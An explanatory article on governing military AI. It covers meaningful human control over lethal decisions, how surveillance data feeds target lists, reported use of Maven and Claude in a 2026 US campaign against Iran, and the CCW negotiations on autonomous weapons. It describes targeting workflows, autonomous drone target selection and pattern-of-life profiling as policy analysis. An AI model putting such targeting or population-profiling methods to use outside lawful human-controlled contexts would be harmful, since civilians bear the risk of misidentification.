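# Human control over lethal decisions and limits on mass surveillance in military AI

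## What the two limits are and how military AI raises them

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces in weapons, intelligence analysis, surveillance, planning, logistics and cyber operations. Two limits recur in proposals to govern it. The first is that people must keep meaningful human control over decisions to kill, which means that people, not machines, actually decide on the use of force. Governments and scholars dispute exactly what this requires. The second is that armed forces and intelligence services must not use AI to watch whole civilian populations. This practice is usually called mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing data on many people without individual grounds for suspicion. Drafts differ on where mass surveillance begins.

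A treaty negotiator or legislator drafting these limits needs wording that covers the conduct they want to restrict without covering other uses. An official who buys software needs to know which of a product's functions the limits affect. A commander has to apply them during an operation, often within minutes, and an auditor has to work out afterwards, from whatever records exist, whether the commander did. "Human control" has no practical meaning for any of them until they can identify when in an attack a person makes a decision and what that person decides.

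### One target, from sensor data to strike

Armed forces divide an attack into steps in different ways. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six phases, from the commander's objectives through target development and the commander's decision to an assessment of the result. For targets that turn up at short notice, Joint Chiefs doctrine (2018) names the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several national doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, and warn that in practice the phases overlap and run in both directions.

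A simple version of the targeting process has six steps: find, identify, select, approve, engage, and assess. Suppose a missile launcher is under trees near a town. A drone camera picks up a shape that was not there the day before (find). An analyst or a program determines whether the shape is a launcher or a fuel lorry (identify). A person or a program then compares the launcher with other possible targets and puts it on the list for attack (select). An officer with the authority to order the strike weighs the evidence, considers the people who live nearby, and decides whether to go ahead (approve). If the officer approves, a missile hits the launcher (engage). New images show whether the launcher still works, and if it does, it goes back on the list (assess).

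In the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, one software system, the Maven Smart System made by the data company Palantir, supported almost all of these steps. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It suggests which unit could best strike a given target, along what line of attack and with which munitions. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Machine-learning models in the system classify objects and attach confidence scores to possible detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. A human officer then authorises the strike or passes the file upward.

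Klare cites a White House count that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. But the pace explains why critics worry most about the approval step.

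### Three kinds of software

Different kinds of military AI are used at different stages of targeting. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets itself. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, which a person must approve. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, can summarise intelligence reports and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

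| Step | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches an area with its own sensors | Scans sensor feeds and flags objects | Retrieves relevant reports |
| Identify | Compares sensor readings with a stored profile | Labels the object, often with a confidence score | Summarises what the reports contain about it |
| Select | Picks the particular target | Ranks and proposes targets | May help to draft or sort a list on request |
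| Approve | No approval of the particular target; a person activated the weapon earlier | Supplies the options from which a person chooses | Supplies the summary that a person reads |
| Engage | Attacks | Suggests a weapon or unit; a person gives the order | No direct role |
| Assess | Usually no role | Compares evidence from before and after | Summarises damage reports |

With an autonomous weapon, a person approves types of target in advance, and the weapon later applies that decision to the particular objects it encounters, as Blanchard and Bruun describe. The operator may therefore not know which object the weapon will hit, when, or where. Weapons can work this way without AI. Some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and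 destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. AI widens the range of things a weapon can search for and the places where it can search, and it can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

The evidence on such weapons is uneven, as two reported cases from Ukraine show. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. For the claim that AI identified the targets, it quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, who has an interest in the story. The second case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation in which experts examined the wreckage and found a small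 Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. According to the investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station and the software then chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. A rule about "selecting targets" has to be able to classify strikes in which people and software share the choice in this way.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, present versions may propose targets, calculate the expected civilian harm from an attack or suggest a course of action. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places their use mainly upstream of the strike, in planning, targeting and evaluation. An autonomous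 weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard is that person's readiness to doubt the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of an officer who becomes a "passive approver".

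Public accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to targeting in Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) rejects the common belief that Claude was the main driver of target acquisition and treats Maven, the system into which the Pentagon had integrated Claude, as more important. Al-Monitor (2026) says Claude let many more people query Maven in natural language, while Klare says the two together generated and ranked target lists. None of these accounts separates Claude's contribution to a target list from Maven's.

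Even a model that only summarises can alter a decision. Suppose an intelligence report calls a building a command post and adds that the source is two years old. If the summary omits the source's age, the approving officer has no sign that anything is missing. One remedy is to link every statement to a source document. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes such a design. The model retrieves and explains passages of military doctrine, and the analyst can trace each conclusion to its source and makes the final decision.

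### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate sorts weapons by a person's role in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person consents. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and "on the loop" to an operator-supervised one. States have not agreed on the loop labels as legal categories. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon whose manufacturer promises a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

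The same weapon can also change label depending on how it is used. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target on its own. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator must make the final decision on each potential target. The people who designed and use the drone have thus chosen to put the operator in the loop, and another user could choose differently.

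The labels also don't determine what the person has chosen. Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. In a hard case described in Just Security, a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive, and they could now search for single tanks. The directive leaves unclear whether the operator's selection of the formation still covers one tank on its own, somewhere else.

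Human control also depends on what the person knows and how much time they have. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always take the final decision to engage. That does not establish whether the officer studied the imagery or clicked on the top item of a ranked list. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". A supervisor on the loop may have only seconds to intervene, or may be unable to because the enemy has jammed the radio link. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea does not approve individual shots, but may still foresee the result better than an officer who quickly approves a long list.

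Jamming also gives armies a practical reason to stop requiring human approval, because a drone that needs approval can't attack once its link is jammed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jammed, and that British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets.

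### What the law of war already requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon on either side of these lines. It binds states, other parties to a conflict and individuals, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that it covers AI like any other means of fighting. Humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. States are still debating whether to add special rules for autonomous weapons, and at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years, Anews reports. Three existing duties matter most.

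Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A soldier may fire at a tank but not at a tractor, even if the two look alike to a heat sensor.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a supply lorry is a lawful target, but a commander must not strike a single lorry if they expect the attack to bring down an occupied block of flats.

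Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking that a target matches its description in the records. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to a preliminary US assessment that Klare describes, intelligence maps did not show that it had long been a school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and it remains unclear whether AI played any part. The case still illustrates the duty to take precautions. Before a strike, someone has to check an old entry against the present state of the building, whether a person or a program put the entry on the target list.

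### How surveillance data reaches a target list

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, so they do not determine whether an army may store a city's phone records. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems raise questions under other bodies of law, including international human rights law. These questions arise because of the data that some of these systems use.

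Militaries can use surveillance data to help choose whom to attack. A government gathers phone locations, contacts and browsing records by intercepting them, or by buying them instead of getting a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can combine them, automatically and for very many people at once, into what *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) calls "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was defending his company's refusal to supply AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That passage concerns civil liberty at home, but the same picture can be used for targeting. Software compares a person's pattern of life (where they sleep, whom they call, how they move) with the patterns of people already under suspicion, and flags those who resemble them as possible targets.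 Journalists have described Israel's Lavender system in Gaza in similar terms. Location data can then help to time the strike. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone signals to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place.

A system that looks for resemblances across a population has to process data on people who have done nothing, and it can wrongly flag many of them even if its error rate is low. Suppose, as an invented example, that a territory has one million inhabitants, 5,000 of them fighters, and that software correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, so more than two thirds of the names on the list are wrong. When fighters are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct hits in this way. Anyone approving names from such a list therefore has much weaker evidence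 than they would assume from the software's accuracy figures.

Human control nonetheless concerns how people decide to use force, while a ban on mass surveillance concerns what a government may collect and infer. A government can break that ban without using force. An officer who carefully examines every name on a list may satisfy the first limit even if the list violates the second. The drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station raises the opposite problem, since nothing in the reported findings suggests that it needed data on the city's inhabitants to pick out a tank of gas. An auditor would check human control through records of who approved what and on what information, and the surveillance ban through the government's databases, purchases and searches.

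The two limits also apply in different places. Amodei objects to domestic surveillance but supports lawful foreign intelligence work. However, the people whose phone records are used to build a wartime target list will usually live abroad. A ban that protects only a state's own residents would not restrict that use of the data.

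## Deciding what counts as meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had imagined a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system applied the law of war properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, called the policy confused. Somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so promising only "human control" rules out very little.

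The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

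The words "individual attacks" matter as much here as "meaningful". One attack may include several targets, such as the lorries of a convoy, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate, timely consideration of the target, surroundings and effects. Many people who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" dropped "individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that readers could then take the phrase to mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. For example, an officer who can switch off an air-defence battery controls the weapon, but may have no say over any particular shot.

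### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, look for a definition in how armed forces already use weapons. They imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon, but without knowing at what or why, and nobody would call this meaningful control.

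A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range seems to be in a similar position, since sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target. The difference, for Horowitz and Scharre, is that the pilot combines this information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. They derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases:

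1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Nobody in the chain needs to know everything about a strike. A pilot who bombs a fixed target relies on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose it, and each of them answers for their own part. This division of responsibility is realistic, but the definition doesn't remove the risk that an outdated map entry will go uncorrected because everyone assumes somebody else has checked it.

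Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two views of the concept's purpose. The first treats it as a design principle that helps armed forces obey the existing law of war, so a weapon that can meet the duties of distinction and proportionality needs nothing more. The second, which they call maximalist, treats it as an additional legal requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful. They take no side, and their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, told treaty delegates the same year that its points did not settle whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it (CNAS, 2015). A drafter has to choose, because the two views lead to different conclusions about a weapon that works well without supervision.

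### Tracking and tracing

A more abstract account comes from the philosophy of free will. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia is not responding to reasons, and someone acting after brainwashing is not using a process of their own. The paper extends the theory to actions that people carry out through machines. The decision process then includes both the machine and the people around it, and must meet two conditions.

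*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so its behaviour must change when those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The system tracks that reason only if it would detect children whenever they were there, would not report them when they were absent, and would act accordingly. A good record is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but had learned to detect snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

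*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

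Neither condition guarantees good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who uses a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander fully understands it, but the attack is still a crime. A rule on human control therefore has to supplement the law of war rather than replace it.

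### An air-defence gun on automatic

A hypothetical case shows what the two conditions add. A gun protects an air base from missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that approaches fast on a steep path, including a damaged friendly jet diving for the runway with its identification signal dead. The manufacturer's engineers found this fault in tests and described it in a technical annex, assuming that the army trains its crews accordingly. The crew have had two days of training, and nobody has told them about the fault. One night they set the gun to automatic, and it shoots down a returning jet.

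Horowitz and Scharre recount that US Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the pilots.

Tracking fails because the crew's reason for using the gun was to destroy attackers, but the gun responds only to speed and angle and would fire whether or not the object was hostile. The same gun might satisfy the tracking condition on a ship in an empty, closed stretch of sea, where everything fast and steep is a missile. Closing the airspace keeps friendly aircraft away from the gun, although it still can't recognise them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept remedies of this kind. In their civilian example, planners could keep a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists under control by giving it a separate lane.

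Tracing fails for a different reason. The crew know that others will hold them to account, but they overestimate what the gun can do. The engineers know its limits but don't regard its use as their responsibility. No single person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split in almost the same terms. It exists even when the gun hits only missiles or nothing at all, so an inspector could find it before anyone died by asking the crew what makes the gun go wrong.

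The theory's tracing condition requires at least one person with the right understanding, and that person may be a designer. If one engineer understood the gun's fault and accepted responsibility for it, the gun would meet the condition even if the crew knew nothing about the fault. A rule for weapons should instead require this understanding from the people who plan, order or carry out the attack.

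### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its user

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. Because the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, its user is uncertain what it will hit, and control has to reduce that uncertainty or compensate for it. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular place, and must exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack.

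Three kinds of limit serve this purpose. Limits on the weapon restrict which types of target it can attack, where and when it can operate, and what effects it can have, or make it shut down when it leaves those bounds. Limits on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces away, for example through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Limits through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. For the gun at the air base, the army could restrict automatic mode to objects faster than any jet, close the approach path while the mode is on, and station a trained supervisor at the controls.

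Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of limits that suits every case, but when one kind of limit is weaker, another must be stricter. When many missiles attack a ship, its crew has no time to make decisions, so the limits on the ship's defensive weapon and its surroundings must be stricter. If an enemy may jam the radio link, the weapon needs a narrow target profile and a fail-safe that works without the link. Weapons aimed at people need human supervision or direct human control in practically all circumstances, because a fighter can gain legal protection at any moment by surrendering or being wounded. For weapons aimed at tanks or missiles, limits on the weapon and its surroundings may sometimes be enough.

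The report has little faith in supervision as the only safeguard. Besides automation bias, supervisors are prone to the opposite fault: they distrust a system that raises false alarms and override it wrongly. They also struggle to grasp a situation when a machine suddenly hands it over. The commander in charge of the Patriots in Iraq described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". One person can't watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine at once. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a team of robots needs:

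people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

A single drone with one payload would need three people. A swarm of ten such drones, the number reported near Bakhmut, would need 21. Few armies would buy a swarm that needed so many operators, since swarms are attractive partly because they need few. The formula is a rule of thumb from research on earlier robots, and better interfaces may lower the number. It still gives a drafter a reason to ask how many weapons one supervisor may watch.

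Engineers need something closer to a specification than "tracking" and "tracing". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. They illustrate them with automated cars and hiring software, so the application to the gun is an extrapolation:

- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. For the gun, the army would write down when automatic mode is permissible and build in a block on its use at other times.
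- People and machine have compatible representations of the situation. The crew's display would show a radar contact as the gun has classified it, with the grounds for the classification.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system. The army could not blame a crew that it had never trained, or that had no permission to leave automatic mode.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Each burst of fire would lead back to a named officer who had approved the mode and knew what that meant.

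The list is useful because someone can check each item before a weapon enters service. But it does not specify how good the display must be or how much training an operator needs to be considered able. Those thresholds have to come from tests on the particular weapon.

### Who answers when the weapon is wrong

Much of the demand for human control comes from the fear of a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow raised it for autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon malfunctions and kills civilians. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target. If the system learned from data, the programmers may have been unable to predict what it would do, and the commander had no reason to expect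 the failure. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. People built, tested and launched the weapon, yet it seems unfair to blame any of them for these deaths.

Many states and lawyers reply that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The legal scholar Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, bases his case on NATO's targeting procedures, which require commanders to plan an attack and choose suitable means. He argues that a commander who follows these procedures will use the weapon only where it will behave as intended, and that a commander who ignores them is at fault, so someone is responsible in either case.

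Roorda's argument depends on commanders being able to foresee how the weapon will behave. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that they can. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to assess before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, how well its operators are trained and whether the staff can switch it off at once. A procedure can require generals to consider all this without giving them the understanding to do so.

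Whether a gap exists also depends on the kind of responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it can owe compensation for the civilian deaths even if no individual is guilty. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intention. The gun's crew had neither, so convicting them just to hold somebody responsible would be unjust. The gap therefore doesn't cover every kind of responsibility, but it does exist for individual blame in cases of honest ignorance. Conventional weapons also produce such cases, but autonomous weapons may produce more, because they put more distance between a person's decision and its outcome. The tracing condition is meant to prevent this kind of ignorance, so that somebody is able and motivated to stop the accident.

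### Too vague, too strict or too easy to satisfy

Critics have objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" on several grounds. Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a definition it risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", which shifts the dispute to what "meaningful" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, report that states agree on retaining human responsibility for lethal decisions but on nothing further. Even supporters of requiring meaningful human control disagree about what it involves.

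The law of war has always used open terms. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes "excessive", as Article 36 observes, and commanders have to make a moral judgement each time. But lawyers and armed forces have argued over proportionality for decades, and a new term lacks that history. The accounts above supply some of the missing content. They agree on the need for informed decisions by people who understand the weapon, and differ mainly on where those people must be and whether they must be able to intervene. A treaty can use "meaningful human control" to state the principle and set specific conditions under it.

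Others object that the requirement would outlaw weapons that hardly anyone considers a problem. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that soldiers have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that even a stone from a sling can't be called back once released. They counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles without a human decision on each shot. They argued that a definition that rules out these systems misses what is new about autonomy and is unlikely to be adopted.

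This objection succeeds against the 2014 wording, though not against the concept. Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information, and its paper already discussed ship-mounted anti-missile guns. Article 36 noted that the argument that these guns are lawful rests on the operator's understanding of how the sensor works and on limits to when or where it operates. Existing practice is also a poor guide to what is acceptable. Armies used anti-personnel mines for generations, relying on fences and warning signs for control. According to Boulanin and colleagues, these measures failed to protect civilians, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned the mines. The comparison with the sling is also limited. A stone lands within seconds, roughly where the slinger aimed it, but the situation can change while a drone searches for an hour, so being able to call the drone back matters far more.

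The hardest objection for an auditor is that a click can satisfy the requirement, since an officer who approves a ranked list item by item performs a "positive action" each time. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish systems that offer users a list to choose from and systems that select a target for users to approve. Both count as remote-controlled weapons if the person truly deliberates. If the person only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

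Supporters can fairly answer that the word "meaningful" is there to exclude approval without deliberation. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. However, the text of a rule cannot show whether an officer deliberated. Someone has to examine how long each decision took, what was on the screen and whether the officer ever refused. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that sincere effort is not enough. A rule that requires only approval therefore fails, but it can meet the objection by also requiring evidence of deliberation.

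### What the rival wordings permit

Two official phrases compete with "meaningful human control". The US directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Boulanin and colleagues see the various phrases as expressing the same basic concern, and Article 36 itself has put less weight on the word "meaningful" than on the idea behind it. Still, lawyers will pay close attention to the differences in wording.

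Judgement is part of making a decision, while control is power over what happens next. A commander who carefully considers a launch but then releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict has exercised judgement with little control. A gunner who fires on command at whatever the screen marks may be able to stop at any moment, but exercises no judgement.

Suppose a drone loses its radio link and searches a district for an hour, attacking vehicles that match a stored profile. Under Article 36's wording, an army could hardly defend its use, because the drone may make several attacks that each need separate thought. The American formula is more permissive. It requires judgement but doesn't specify when, so a commander could exercise it before launch, and the word "levels" implies that the amount may vary. The directive adds practical safeguards. Horowitz and Scharre list several from the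 2012 version, including realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and training. A drone that met all of them could qualify even though nobody approved its particular targets. The safeguards therefore restrain more than the phrase does, and a drafter who copied only the phrase would lose most of the directive's effect.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is stricter in one respect, since it requires both judgement and control. But "context-appropriate" can be read in two ways. In the spirit of Boulanin and colleagues, it means that an army must compensate for a difficult context. If jamming makes supervision impossible, the army must narrow the targets and shorten the search, or leave the drone on the ground. An army under pressure might instead argue that intense jamming makes less control appropriate. A text that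 adopts the phrase should therefore state a minimum that applies in every context and specify who decides what the context requires.

Hepworth and colleagues would go further and replace control with "meaningful human command", because they think "control" presupposes machines with little autonomy and commanders who manage every detail. Many Western armies instead practise mission command, in which leaders set out their intent, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trust subordinates to find the means. Applied to machines, this would permit the jammed drone so long as it stayed within the commander's intent and risk limit. The analogy is weakest on trust. A lieutenant can understand why an order was given, notice that it no longer makes sense and face a court martial for a massacre. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No", depending on the context, to whether machines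 can meet several principles of mission command. Until a machine can recognise that its orders have become wrong, replacing control with command would leave out the safeguard that makes delegation to soldiers tolerable.

### Questions a drafter must answer

Whichever phrase a drafter prefers, the text will restrain armed forces only if it settles five matters that the phrases leave open.

Control could rest with the operator, the commander who orders the attack, the planners or the designers. Several people usually share it, which can strengthen or dilute it. The text should identify which role makes the final decision and ensure that whoever holds that role has the authority to refuse. It may also need to limit how many weapons or targets one person handles.

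Human control may apply to the weapon, its selection of targets or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, focuses on the selection and engagement of targets. A text that refers to "attacks" must specify when one attack ends and the next begins. Otherwise an army could describe an hour of searching and shooting as a single attack, and one decision at the start would cover all of it.

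Designers control a weapon by shaping it years before anyone uses it, and commanders control it by setting its limits before launch. Both kinds of control matter, but neither group can know who has entered the target area since. A drafter has to decide how long before the weapon fires the last human judgement may be made, and whether the answer should differ between a closed stretch of sea and a town.

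A definition of meaningful human control has to state what the person in control must know. "Full awareness" is impossible, and "adequate information" is too vague without a list of what it includes. A minimum would cover the grounds for treating the object as a target, the presence of civilians, the expected effects and the known ways the weapon fails. The gun's crew did not have that last piece of information, so a text that mentions only information about the target would not have covered the problem.

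An operator's right to intervene is useless if the weapon acts within a second or the communications link is down. A rule can require a working way to abort and enough time to use it. Where physical limits or enemy action make that impossible, the rule can require the weapon to shut itself down at a fixed time or boundary, or forbid the use altogether.

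## Writing an international rule on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on a text on autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A new protocol could add rules on autonomous weapons, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

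In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group, chaired by Dutch Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists that report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The clauses quoted below come from an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. (LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for "lethal autonomous weapons systems".) The main evidence for later changes is a series of UN transcripts, which are generated by speech-recognition software and are not official records. They show what delegates believed they had adopted, but they are not reliable for exact wording.

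### The definition and its exception

The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if operators set the parameters of the target in advance. Despite the word "lethal", a weapon that an army uses only to destroy objects also meets it.

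Sari (2026) doubts that a list of functions can determine which weapons are autonomous. People narrow the possible targets by operational and legal criteria, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not identify or select targets entirely on its own. Sari would define such weapons by how the operator and the system divide the work.

The adopted definition makes this kind of division through an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". According to the UN transcript, the chair put on record how the group understood the phrase a few hours before the adoption. A specific group is one that the people who plan, order or carry out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category of targets does not qualify, so a weapon is autonomous if people specify only the category and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack.

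The exception closely resembles the US directive's provision that semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because they use autonomous functions to hit targets that a person has identified.

The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the definition by calling a drone's autonomous attack mode a secondary feature.

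However, the capability test and the exception can conflict. In the earlier example, a brigade sends drones against one tank formation. If the drones can search for any tank of that model, their capability makes them autonomous, but the brigade's choice of target suggests that the exception applies. The chair asked states to read the two sentences "together and consistently", but that does not settle which one prevails. His reading is more helpful once the formation has scattered, because a drone that then looks for any tank of the right model is choosing within a category.

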